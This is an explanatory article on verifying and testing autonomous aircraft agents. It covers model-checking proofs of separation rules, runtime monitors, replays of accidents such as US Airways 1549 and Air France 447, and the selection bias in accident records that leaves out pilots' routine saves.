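Proving that an aircraft stays 500 feet from other objects requires a model that includes distances, so Webster, Cameron and colleagues added them in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. They recorded an avoidance manoeuvre in a flight simulator and built a simpler version of it in the model checker, with positions, headings and speeds. An intruder flew straight at the aircraft at the same constant altitude, without turning. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed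 for this encounter.

The property was that the Executive never believes the separation is less than 500 feet. It held when the sensor could detect the intruder from 20,000 feet away. It also held in all 1,001 cases when the checker varied this range in one-metre steps down to about 16,700 feet. The closest approach was 1,129 feet with the longest range and 944 feet with the shortest.

In the flight simulator, however, the same encounter at the longest range brought the aircraft within 820 feet of each other. The model had overestimated the gap by 309 feet, probably because its aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one took time to turn. The researchers measured the simulator's turn rate as 0.83 degrees per second and added it to the model, which reduced the model's closest approach to 929 feet. They checked the property again and it still held. The remaining difference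 of 109 feet may have come from the time an aircraft needs to roll into a turn, which the model still left out.

The agent passed both times, but by a smaller margin than the first proof suggested. If the full 309-foot error also applied at the shortest sensor range, the true gap there would be about 635 feet instead of 944. By the same rough estimate, the aircraft would break the 500-foot rule if it did not detect the intruder until about 14,300 feet, a range the researchers did not check.

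Webster and colleagues point out that a more detailed model does not always give a stronger proof. When the sensor is a simple yes-or-no alert, the checker can try both values and cover every choice the Executive could make in response. Once the model includes actual flight paths, the checker covers only the modelled paths, and if none of them triggers the alert, it never examines the Executive's response. The researchers suggest using several models with different amounts of detail. In this project, model checking also found the fuel fault that the simulator had missed, while the simulator exposed the unrealistic turns.

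### From obeying the rules to flying like a pilot

The 2014 paper claims to establish that an autonomous system is "equivalent" to a human pilot, if only to a limited extent. It says the other formal work it reviews on aircraft and spacecraft does not do this. The claim is too strong if equivalence means making the same decisions, because the rules leave many decisions open. Experts supplied requirements for the Liverpool studies, but the researchers did not compare the agent's decisions with those of pilots. They have evidence only that the agent complies with some of the rules, as they interpret them.

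That evidence may be hard to extend to all the Rules of the Air, which the researchers themselves describe as neither precise nor unambiguous. Some rules depend on what is likely or on what another pilot intends. One requires an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so after landing", which the basic "always" and "eventually" operators of temporal logic do not capture. Sogokon and colleagues think formalising all the rules would be impractical. A Liverpool master's thesis by Liu did translate 60 of them, but it focused on the translation rather than on verifying an aircraft. More work could close the gap between 8 properties and 60 rules, but it would not settle what the vague rules mean.

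A more serious gap is that nearly all the formulas concern the agent's beliefs. Under the taxi rule, the agent must believe it has clearance whenever it believes it is taxiing. If it mistakes another aircraft's clearance for its own, it can taxi onto an active runway without breaking the formula. The main proofs assume that the sensors are accurate and that the Planner and flight controls work correctly.

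Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested the effect of an unreliable sensor using PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a property holds. With a sensor that detected 95% of approaching objects, the agent turned right as it should on only 87% of the paths through the model that included an approaching object. The figure is probably lower than 95% because a path can include several encounters, and a single missed object breaks the rule for the whole path.

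Cameron and colleagues report a similar calculation for a much better sensor. With an error rate of 0.01%, the model satisfied the head-on rule 99.98% of the time, or all but once in 5,000 runs. They class a failure to sense and avoid as catastrophic, so the limit of one in a billion flight hours applies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of modelled runs and the second is an hourly rate, and most missed aircraft would not cause a collision. Still, the results show how an aircraft with flawless decision rules can depend on an imperfect sensor. The 95% calculation also covered only missed objects, not false alarms, which could make the aircraft turn unnecessarily towards other traffic.

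The researchers anticipated much of this criticism. Webster and colleagues write in their first paper that showing conformity with the rules is not sufficient evidence for certification, and they offer it as one piece of evidence among others. They also warn that engineers would have to validate both the model and the properties. The 2014 paper adds that the model checker itself would need a rigorous assessment before a regulator could accept its results. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes checking an agent against the Rules of the Air as "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence in autonomous aircraft.

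The agent that turned left to avoid a left-turning aircraft broke the literal head-on rule, and the researchers considered this an improvement. If they were right, good piloting requires an agent to follow the rules except when a competent pilot would have good reason not to. The hard part of proving that an agent does this is writing down the exceptions.

### Deadlines and distances in newer work

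Two papers from the summer of 2026 address weaknesses that the Liverpool work left open. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* translates procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization's Doc 4444, which governs air traffic control, into temporal logic with time limits. Its formulas refer to particular aircraft, flight levels and runways, and to events such as a controller's clearance or a pilot's readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. Because each observation has a timestamp, a formula can require a readback within, say, ten seconds instead of "eventually". The method checks a record of what people and aircraft did, so it can catch a breach that a simplified model would have missed, but it cannot show that no breach will ever occur.

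*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors, which are small programs that watch an aircraft while it flies. One of its examples tests whether an uncrewed aircraft has stayed "well clear" of another. This replaces the vague phrase "danger of collision" with a boundary calculated from the two aircraft's relative positions and velocities. Part of the calculation is the time until they are closest horizontally. If **s** is the intruder's relative position and **v** its relative velocity, the time is:

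```
t = −(s · v) / (v · v)
```

For an intruder 6,000 metres directly ahead and closing at 120 metres per second, t is 50 seconds. A negative value means the aircraft are already moving apart. A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude.

The paper uses a tool called CopilotVerifier to check that the monitor's compiled code behaves as its specification requires. Engineers can therefore apply a precise test to the aircraft's measured flight path as well as to the agent's beliefs. But the measurements come from sensors, so if the sensors miss an intruder, the monitor will too.

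## How are accident reports used to test the rules?

In an accident replay, testers rebuild the last minutes of a flight in a simulator, place the agent in that reconstruction and observe what it does. Accident reports are often detailed enough for this because investigators recover the flight recorders, work out a timeline and interview survivors. Accidents often begin with something nobody anticipated, so replays can test the agent in situations missing from the requirements that proofs and monitors check.

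US Airways Flight 1549 is a good example because the crew faced one main decision. On 15 January 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese just after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later used simulators to test whether he could have reached an airport instead.

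### The steps of a replay

A replay of this accident would have five steps:

1. Extract the timeline from the flight data and voice recorders.
2. Record what the crew could know at each moment, leaving out anything investigators learned later.
3. Identify the decision to test, which here is where to land.
4. Put the agent in the aircraft's position at that moment, with the same height, speed, wind and failures, and let it act.
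5. Compare the outcome with what happened to the real flight and with what other choices would probably have led to.

The voice recording and flight data give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:27:11 | The birds hit |
| 15:27:15 | The captain notices both engines losing power |
| 15:27:30 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 3,060 feet |
| 15:27:33 | The captain radios that they are turning back towards LaGuardia |
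| 15:28:11 | He turns down LaGuardia's runway 13 and says they may end up in the Hudson |
| 15:28:50 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 15:29:28 | He tells the controller they will be in the Hudson |
| 15:30:43 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

The second step is easy to get wrong because the tester knows from the report that neither engine would recover, and the crew did not. More than a minute after the strike, the captain remarked that the left engine was coming back up a little. If the tester loads the belief "both engines lost for good" into the agent's memory at 15:27:11, the agent skips a diagnosis that took up part of the crew's time.

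In the third step, the tester chooses the moment at which the agent starts, and that choice can decide the result. The captain first planned to return to LaGuardia and gave up that plan within 40 seconds. An agent that starts at the moment of the bird strike may still have several runways to choose from, but by 15:28:11 the river may be the only option left.

In the fourth step, once the agent does something the crew did not do, the recording no longer shows what happens next, and more recorded data would not help. The simulator has to predict how the damaged aircraft glides and how controllers and other traffic respond, and any error in those predictions becomes an error in the test.

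### Why the same report cannot both write a rule and test it

Engineers also use accident reports to write rules, because written procedures have gaps. Airbus designed its checklist for losing both engines for failures above 20,000 feet, since airliners spend most of their time at high altitude. To restart an engine, the checklist called for 300 knots, a speed the crew of Flight 1549 judged they could not reach. An agent that followed this step literally might have dived to gain speed and lost the height it needed to glide.

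After reading the report, an engineer might add a rule like this one:

```
Goal(land) : Belief(no_thrust),
             Belief(no_runway_in_reach),
             Belief(river_in_reach)
           <- Action(turn_to_river),
              Goal(ditch)
```

This may well be a good rule. But if the engineer then tests it by replaying Flight 1549, the test is circular, because the rule came from the report on that flight. If the agent lands on the river, the result shows only that the rule works as written, which is verification by the definitions used earlier. It gives no evidence that the agent would cope with the next double engine failure, which might happen over a city with no river.

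Patchett and Sastry's plan to learn appropriate responses from published reports avoids this problem only if the test emergencies come from different reports. Suppose engineers have 100 reports. They write rules from 70 and set aside the other 30 for testing, and the finished agent handles 18 of the 30 acceptably. They then study the 12 failures, add rules and rerun the test, and the agent passes all 30. Only the first score is evidence about unseen accidents, because the engineers had used the test reports to write rules by the time of the second. They need new reports to test the improved agent.

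Keeping the reports used to write the rules separate from those used to test them may not be enough, because accidents resemble one another. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) discusses two flights that lost reliable airspeed readings. A wasps' nest had blocked one of the tubes that measure airspeed on Birgenair 301, and ice blocked those on Air France 447. If an agent's rules came from the first accident, the second is only partly a new test. For a harder test, testers should hold back whole groups of similar accidents. They should also ask which accidents the experts who wrote the rules had read about, since almost all pilots have heard of the landing on the Hudson.

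### A landing planner older than the accident

Using software written before an accident ensures that it contains no lessons from that accident. Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, replayed an accident with a program from 2004–2005 that plans landings for aircraft without thrust. The program finds the runways within gliding range, ranks them by features such as length, wind and safety margin, and plans a path to the best one it can reach. For the replay, Atkins changed only the figures that describe how an A320 glides.

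She started the planner from positions four seconds apart in the flight data, counting from the aircraft's highest point. She assumed no thrust, although the engines were still producing a little.

| Seconds after the highest point | Height | Runway chosen at LaGuardia |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,026 feet | 31, into the wind |
| 8 | 2,949 feet | 13, with a tailwind |
| 12 | 2,789 feet | 22, with a crosswind |
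| 16 | Lower still | None in reach |

In eight seconds, the planner went from its highest-ranked runway to its lowest-ranked one. Four seconds later, it had no runway options left. Each calculation took less than a second.

The paper's summary gives the limit as about sixteen seconds after the bird strike, but the calculations start from the aircraft's highest point, which it reached about 19 seconds after the strike on the timeline above. The last successful plan therefore began roughly 31 seconds after the strike, and the failed one roughly 35 seconds after.

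This is better evidence than a replay of a rule copied from the report, but it is still one accident, and Atkins chose one of exactly the type the planner was built to handle. The planner also solved an easier problem than the captain did. It had no information about terrain or the river, so once no runway was within reach, it could not suggest anywhere to land. While a runway was still within reach, it did not compare a barely reachable runway with the water. The captain considered both, and told the NTSB that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice" because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land.

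### How hindsight changes the verdict

In April 2009, the NTSB had already had pilots fly the accident in an engineering simulator at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse, after fully briefing them on what would happen. Investigators discarded 5 of the 20 attempts to reach an airport because of poor data or simulator faults. In 8 of the other 15, the pilot turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully. These successes came in 5 of 7 attempts at runway 13, 2 of 6 at runway 22, and 1 of 2 at Teterboro.

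The pilots' poor record on runway 22 suggests a weakness in the planner's last solution. A path can be flyable in theory but leave so little margin that most pilots miss the runway. An agent using an autopilot might fly the path more accurately, but testers would have to show this with the real autopilot.

Investigators then allowed for the time a crew needs to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do. They made one run with a 35-second delay, towards runway 13, and the landing failed. A single run is weak evidence, but it agrees with Atkins's calculation that no runway was within reach at about that moment.

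Suppose an agent replays the accident, turns back at once and lands on runway 13. A tester concludes that it did better than the captain, who lost the aircraft. If the tester adds the 35 seconds, the same decision ends in a crash, and the captain looks far better than the agent. The verdict therefore depends on how much time the tester thinks the decision-maker should have had.

When the documents came out, CBS News reported that an immediate return would have "barely" succeeded, and that the captain could not have known it would. According to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus called a return to runway 13 technically feasible but still thought the river was the most appropriate choice. The NTSB also agreed with the captain, concluding that ditching was a better choice than trying to land at an airport, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

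These judgements are fair to the captain, but they don't show how an agent should be judged. The 35 seconds allow for human recognition and thought. An agent connected to the engine sensors might need much less time, so giving it the same delay would hide a real advantage. It would still need some time, because it also has to work out whether the loss of thrust is real and permanent. The tester should feed it the raw sensor data and measure how long it takes.

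Hindsight can also make the river look safer than it did at the time. Pilots in Toulouse practised touching down on water at the shallow angle of half a degree that the aircraft's certification assumed. In 11 of 12 usable runs they came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique succeeded. The real aircraft landed successfully at 3.4 degrees, which was outside the limits engineers had planned for. An agent that chose the river in a replay should not get full marks merely because the real landing worked.

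A fairer test would run each option many times from the moment of decision, with small changes in wind, gliding performance and delay, and compare how often each one ends in harm. According to the Toulouse figures, even an immediate turn to runway 13, over a densely populated city, failed in two of seven attempts. Seven attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but the two failures show why one successful simulator landing does not prove that turning back was the right decision.

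### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

The driverless car company Waymo has used replays on a larger scale. In a 2021 study, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They ran 91 simulations with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash occurred. In the other 39, it replaced the road user who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made 4 less severe and did not change the outcome of the other 3, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

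The 52 successes are less impressive because many fatal crashes start when a driver speeds or runs a red light, and software can prevent those simply by driving legally. The response cases are a better test of skill, but a score of 32 out of 39 means little without an estimate of how many of those crashes a good human driver would have avoided.

In 2022, Waymo's researchers compared the company's software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. This is a demanding reference, since no real driver is always attentive. In reconstructed crashes where the simulated driver had to respond, the model prevented 62.5% and Waymo's software prevented 75%. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and the software by 93%.

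Waymo did all of this work itself, with crashes from an area where it already operated. It has since reported that, over 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That comparison uses ordinary drivers instead of the ideal one, so it measures something different from the replays. It also includes ordinary driving, which a collection of fatal crashes leaves out. Aviation accident reports have a similar gap, because they rarely describe flights on which a pilot noticed a problem and fixed it.

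### Working out what the pilot believed

To learn from a crew's mistake, an engineer has to know more than what information was available. Two pilots with the same instruments can believe different things, and the agent needs a different rule depending on which belief caused the accident. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe developed Agent Safety Logic to infer such beliefs from what a pilot did. It combines three ideas:

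- K(P) means that the pilot knows P. Nobody can know something false, so P must be true.
- B(P) means that the pilot believes P. A belief can be false, but the pilot cannot believe both P and its opposite.
- An action is safe only under certain conditions, and a pilot takes an action only if he believes it is safe.

The last idea lets an analyst reason backwards from a pilot's actions to his beliefs. If a pilot pulled the nose up, he must have believed that the aircraft was in a state where doing so was safe. If the aircraft was actually in a different state, the analyst can work out what information the pilot was missing.

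The original logic describes a single moment. Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, extends it to a dynamic version in which actions change both the situation and what people know about it. Each action in this version has one set of conditions that make it possible and a stricter set that make it safe.

His main example is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice probably blocked a probe that measures airspeed, and the airspeed readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from their normal mode to one called Alternate 2, which lacks some protections against stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach reduces this moment to a few facts:

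```
Situation:     mode = Alternate 2
               left and middle airspeed = very slow
               right airspeed = cruise
Action:        hard nose up
Safe only if:  mode = Normal
               all three airspeeds = cruise
```

The recorders did not store the right-hand reading, so he assumes it was correct. If P stands for the safety conditions in the last two lines, the argument runs as follows:

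```
1. not P             the situation contradicts P
2. not K(P)          nobody can know something false
3. B(P)              he acted, so he believed it was safe
4. B(K(P))           if he believed P, he believed he knew P
5. not K(not K(P))   so he did not know that he did not know P
```

Line 5 follows because knowing something implies believing it. If the pilot had known that he did not know P, he would also have believed that he did not know it, which contradicts line 4. Logicians call awareness of one's own ignorance "negative introspection", and Ahrenbach concludes that the pilot lacked it. He suggests that a flight computer could make the same inference in flight and show the pilot the missing information.

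Ahrenbach checked the result in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. He also proved a general version that covers any pilot who takes any action while its safety conditions are false. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of pilots. Line 3 is the doubtful assumption, because a pilot who pulls back in panic may have no belief about safety at all, and another may know that an action is dangerous but think every alternative is worse.

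### Why the 2018 review rejected the diagnosis

Alves and colleagues examined the original logic in an appendix to their report for ARIAS, a NASA-funded project on the safety of increasingly autonomous aircraft. They rebuilt the logic in another proof tool, PVS, and the proofs passed, but they still found the conclusions unconvincing.

One example is Air India 855. The captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right, so he commanded a steep bank to the left and crashed. In the logic, the false statement is "all the instruments show a right bank". Alves and colleagues point out that nothing in the formulas connects this statement with the captain's action. On any day except 25 December, an analyst could replace it with "today is Christmas Day" and the proof would still work. The conclusion would then be that the captain crashed because he failed to realise that he did not know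 the date.

The dynamic version partly answers this objection because it attaches safety conditions to each action. But an analyst still chooses those conditions, and Coq would accept irrelevant ones.

The reviewers also think the diagnosis is needlessly complicated. From the same assumptions, they prove that the Air India captain held a false belief, which is a simpler, more commonsense explanation. They add that Ahrenbach and Goodloe left out a standard axiom under which people always know what they don't know, and then blamed the accidents on the lack of that awareness. Adding the axiom would not help, because combined with the others it implies that all of a pilot's beliefs are true.

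Their most practical objection is that the logic gives the same diagnosis for very different accidents. The pilots of Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 knew their instruments were faulty, but could not fly safely without them. An engineer who accepted the diagnosis might give an agent a rule for noticing gaps in its knowledge, when the agent needed a way to fly without airspeed data.

Alves and colleagues tried a simpler approach to Air France 447. They wrote small models of the aircraft and the pilot and used a model checker to search for a route to a stall. It found one in four steps:

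1. The airspeed probes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection switches off.
2. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off and that the instruments disagree, but still believes the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls back on the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

This is much easier to follow than beliefs about knowledge, and it identifies a false belief that a designer could address. But the researchers had written the pilot's mistaken response into the model, so finding it is no surprise. They call the example trivialised and say that both approaches need more research before anyone could recommend or reject them.

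### Many explanations for the same actions

Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the pilot's commands is that he believed the aircraft was in its normal mode. In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues found many other explanations. They note that French investigators had raised the possibility that the pilots thought they were flying too fast. Pulling back would have been the right response if they were, but it is the wrong response to a stall.

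Their model divides the accident into four moments and lists what the pilot observed and did at each. Where his actions contradict his observations and training, a program looks for the smallest sets of beliefs, observations or rules that he could have ignored to make his behaviour consistent. At the first moment, for instance, the stall alarm sounds, the aircraft shakes and the instruments show a sudden acceleration, and the pilot pulls back. He may have ignored the alarm and stopped associating the shaking with a stall, or ignored the shaking and not connected the alarm with a stall.

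Over the four moments, these choices produced 903 possible explanations. Some contained all the factors the investigators had proposed, and others were different but believable. Still others were absurd, such as one in which a professional pilot forgot every sign of a stall or excessive speed at once. The researchers sorted the explanations by hand, using patterns for known biases such as preferring information that confirms existing beliefs.

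The number 903 depends on their simplified list of rules and observations, but it is a useful warning for anyone writing rules from reports. The recorded actions don't establish what the crew was thinking, so a rule that addresses the most obvious explanation may miss the real one. This problem is much smaller with an agent because the tester can compare the beliefs in the agent's memory with the true state of the simulated aircraft.

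### Changing the circumstances at Überlingen

Other accidents involve several people and machines, and no single decision explains them. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues modelled the collision of a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a likely collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. A controller told the Tupolev crew to descend just before TCAS told them to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended, while the Boeing crew also descended, following their TCAS instruction.

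The controller was working alone because his colleague was resting. Maintenance had left him with a less capable radar system and no working telephone link to neighbouring centres, and a late arrival was taking up his attention. Rungta and colleagues modelled the people, equipment and locations in Brahms, a language for simulating how people work together. An analyst can restore the telephones, add the second controller or change other starting conditions, then rerun the simulation. The researchers also used model checking with these simulations to explore far more sequences of events than individual runs could cover.

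Like Agent Safety Logic and Fouillard's model, the Brahms model analyses human behaviour in an accident. None of them contains the rules of an agent that will fly an aircraft, so none validates such an agent. But an engineer could borrow the idea of changing the circumstances, and test an agent on variations of the accident. This would reveal, for example, whether an agent that avoids the collision exactly as it happened would fail if the controller's instruction came five seconds later.

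Überlingen also shows why a replay should not judge an agent by the outcome alone. Under the rules, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. The Boeing crew immediately followed its TCAS instructions and still died. An agent in their place could make the correct decision and still collide, because the outcome also depended on the other crew.

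## What do accident records leave out?

Accident replays test an agent only on flights that ended in an accident. Suppose pilots meet the same failure 1,000 times, handle it well 999 times and crash once. Investigators write a long report on the crash, and hardly anyone writes about the other flights. An engineer who reads the report learns one way the situation can go wrong, but not that pilots nearly always handled it well, or how.

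Statisticians call this selection bias, where the cases an analyst sees differ systematically from the unseen ones. The NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, illustrate it with a story from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that returned from missions and at first assumed that the armour should go where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. Accident reports have the opposite gap, because they leave out the flights that ended safely.

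The bias matters because some companies use accident records to argue that aircraft would be safer without pilots. In 2022 the trade publication The Air Current described a white paper from Wisk, a Boeing-backed developer of pilotless air taxis. Wisk cited a Boeing finding that human error accounts for about 80% of aeroplane accidents, and argued that autonomous systems would help eliminate those errors. But that figure doesn't count the accidents pilots prevented, which an agent that replaces them would also have to prevent.

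### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

Accident records miss the times when pilots intervene to keep a flight safe. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, estimated in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* (2021) that pilots do this more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes.

His colleague Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a NASA webinar, gives the numbers behind the estimate. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, counting only those that killed someone or wrecked the aircraft. The rest is arithmetic:

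```
Flights without an accident:      244,000,000 − 388   =  243,999,612
Flights with an intervention:     20% of 243,999,612  ≈   48,799,922
Accidents involving human error:  80% of 388          ≈          310
Interventions per such accident:  48,799,922 ÷ 310    ≈      157,400
```

According to Holbrook, pilots intervened to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Holbrook attributes this figure to the 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, which American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers produced together. The working group had summary results covering 9,155 flights worldwide from line operations safety audits (LOSA), in which trained observers watch crews on a sample of an airline's ordinary flights.

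### What the estimate assumes

The weakest inference is that crews who managed a malfunction kept the flight safe by doing so. Some malfunctions would destroy an aircraft if the crew ignored them, but others would only delay it. Holbrook and colleagues say the malfunctions required the crew to intervene and that recovery was seamless in most cases, but that does not establish how many of those flights would otherwise have crashed.

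The meaning of the ratio depends on how many interventions prevented an accident. If one in 1,000 did, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one their errors contributed to. If only one in 157,000 did, they prevented about as many as their errors contributed to. The published figure is compatible with both because it compares routine actions with accidents. Comparing accidents prevented with accidents pilots' errors contributed to would be fairer, but nobody has counted the accidents prevented.

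The other assumptions matter less. The 80% is the top of a 70% to 80% range that Holbrook took from a 2003 book. Using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000. The observed flights may not represent airlines everywhere, but the ratio would still be almost 79,000 even if the true rate of interventions were 10%.

The estimate also leaves out much of what pilots do. The British pilots' union BALPA argues in *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety* that the real rate of successful interventions is probably much higher, because the figure covers only aircraft malfunctions. A union has an interest in this conclusion, but the observations give it some support. The working group reports that crews faced adverse weather on almost 60% of normal flights and completed only one flight in ten as originally planned and programmed. But some of the mistakes pilots correct are their own.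 Removing the pilot removes both the mistake and the correction, so those corrections shouldn't count as work the agent has to take over.

Barshi gets a larger number by attributing every accident to human limitations and every safe flight to human capabilities. He divides 243,999,612 safe flights by 388 accidents to get 628,865 successes per accident, which he considers closer to how airlines really operate. However, this ratio would be the same whether pilots had prevented a million accidents or none, so it cannot help anyone decide what an agent must be able to do.

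The label "pilot error" can also leave out the conditions the pilot faced. The Air Current discusses the January 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others, which the NTSB attributed to the pilot's decision to continue flying by sight into cloud. The pilot also had no practical instrument routes for helicopters and was under pressure to complete the trip. An agent might well avoid the crash in a replay, but a pilot with better routes and less pressure might also have avoided it.

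### Work that the aircraft's designers left to the pilot

Some of the problems pilots catch are never recorded because catching them is an expected part of the job. The working group found that the aviation system relies on pilots to reduce risk. For example, regulators may accept a less precise navigation system if the pilot will check a map before take-off to confirm that the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of where the system shows it. Some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and pilots are expected to check the one they select.

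An engineer could read many accident reports without learning about either task. An agent without a rule for checking a holding pattern would fly whatever pattern the database contained. It would pass every replay in which the database was right. It would also satisfy a formal property that refers only to its beliefs, since it would believe it was in the correct pattern.

### How many missed saves cancel out the accidents prevented?

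Suppose a fleet's pilots have 10 accidents through their own errors and make 100,000 routine saves, small actions that stop a problem from getting worse. Engineers replay the 10 accidents with an agent, and it prevents 8. On the accident record alone, the agent looks five times as safe as the pilots.

Now assume every save was essential, so each one the agent misses leads to an accident. The agent has the 2 accidents it failed to prevent, plus one for each missed save. It matches the pilots' total of 10 if it misses 8 saves, or 0.008% of them. If it handles 99.99% of the saves correctly, it misses 10 and has 12 accidents, which makes it less safe than the pilots.

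In reality, many missed saves would do no harm. If *c* is the share of missed saves that end in an accident, the agent becomes less safe than the pilots when the fraction it misses exceeds:

```
f = 8 ÷ (100,000 × c)
```

| Missed saves that end in an accident | Fraction the agent can miss before it is less safe | Number of saves |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.008% | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 800 |
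| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 8,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 100% | 100,000 |

The fraction of saves that the agent can acceptably miss ranges from almost none to all, depending on how many of the saves were essential, which accident reports do not record. Improving the agent's replay score changes this fraction much less. If every save was essential, even an agent that prevents all 10 recorded accidents can acceptably miss at most 0.01% of the saves.

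A test of 1,000 randomly chosen saves would probably not detect the problem either. If every save is essential, an agent that misses 0.016% of them, twice the limit, would handle all 1,000 without a miss about 85% of the time.

Engineers could estimate *c* by simulating a sample of real saves, starting each simulation just before the pilot acted and leaving out the action. If 3 of 3,000 simulated flights crashed, *c* would be about 1 in 1,000, and the agent could miss roughly 8% of the saves. With only three crashes, the estimate would be rough, and it would depend on the assumptions used to simulate the rest of the flight.

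The example leaves out two other effects. More reliable equipment could remove the need for many interventions, as The Air Current points out, which would help the agent. But the agent and the aircraft designed around it could also fail in ways that piloted aircraft don't.

### Failures that appear when the pilot leaves the aircraft

Accident records from crewed flights contain no cases of a pilot losing the data link to the aircraft, which is one of the main hazards for remotely piloted aircraft. In his doctoral thesis, *On the derivation and analysis of decision architectures for unmanned aircraft systems*, Patchett (2013) therefore compared accidents involving crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He paid particular attention to how people controlled the uncrewed ones, because he wanted to predict what accidents an autonomous aircraft would have.

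Patchett devised a new classification of the pilot's remoteness from the aircraft and identified remoteness as a major contributor to accidents. This makes accidents involving uncrewed aircraft hard to use as evidence about autonomy. If a remote pilot crashed because a command arrived late, an agent on board might have avoided the accident. If the pilot crashed because no sensor detected a vibration that someone in the cockpit would have felt, an agent using the same sensors would miss it too.

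He then built what he called a preliminary Bayesian model of uncrewed aircraft accidents. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to causes and their effects, and revises them as evidence arrives. In an invented example, an uncrewed aircraft loses its link on one flight in 100. Flights with a lost link crash one time in 500, and other flights crash one time in 25,000. Over five million flights, there would be 100 crashes after a lost link and 198 others. So if an aircraft crashes, the chance that it had lost its link is about one in three, even though only 1% of flights lose their link.

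An engineer can use such a model to predict the effect of an agent. If an agent on board made a crash after a lost link ten times less likely, the total would fall from 298 crashes to 208, a drop of 30%. The factor of ten is the weak point, because it has to come from simulation or judgement until aircraft with that agent have flown a great deal. Patchett's predictions have the same weakness, because he was extrapolating from aircraft under other forms of control.

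He then analysed situations that an uncrewed aircraft may encounter: avoiding other traffic, a failure in managing the mission, take-off and landing, and the loss of its link or communications. He concluded that autonomy had clear safety benefits in these cases. He thought that, with his proposed changes, uncrewed aircraft could approach the safety of conventional crewed aircraft using existing technology, though designers would need a substantially different decision architecture. He was making a prediction about aircraft nobody had yet built, and he did not predict an equivalent level of safety.

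### What incident reports, flight data and observers can add

Schemes such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System let pilots report events that did not end in an accident. The NASA system received an average of 1,964 reports a week when Holbrook and colleagues wrote. These reports often explain what the pilot intended and why, which accident investigators may never find out. But pilots write them from memory and choose what to report. The working group warns that the number of reports about a problem cannot show how often it occurs.

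Routine saves are especially scarce in these reports. Pilots told Holbrook and colleagues that they saw adapting to everyday disturbances as part of the job, so they had little reason to report it. A report that describes a problem may still contain a good account of how the crew noticed and handled it. An engineer could turn that account into a decision rule, but could not use the reports to calculate how often the autonomous pilot would need that rule.

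Flight data recorders work without anyone having to remember events or choose to report them, but airlines often examine only the flights that exceeded a preset limit. Holbrook and colleagues looked for crews who had acted before exceeding a limit, whose flights such a search would miss. One crew reset its speed early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet, and another slowed its descent for the same purpose.

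Flight recorders store what happened but not why. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4% fully followed the altitudes and tracks in the published arrival procedures. Some of the other crews may have deviated to avoid storms, and others may have had worse reasons. An agent that always followed the published procedures would fly differently from most of these crews, and the flight data alone can't show whether it would be safer.

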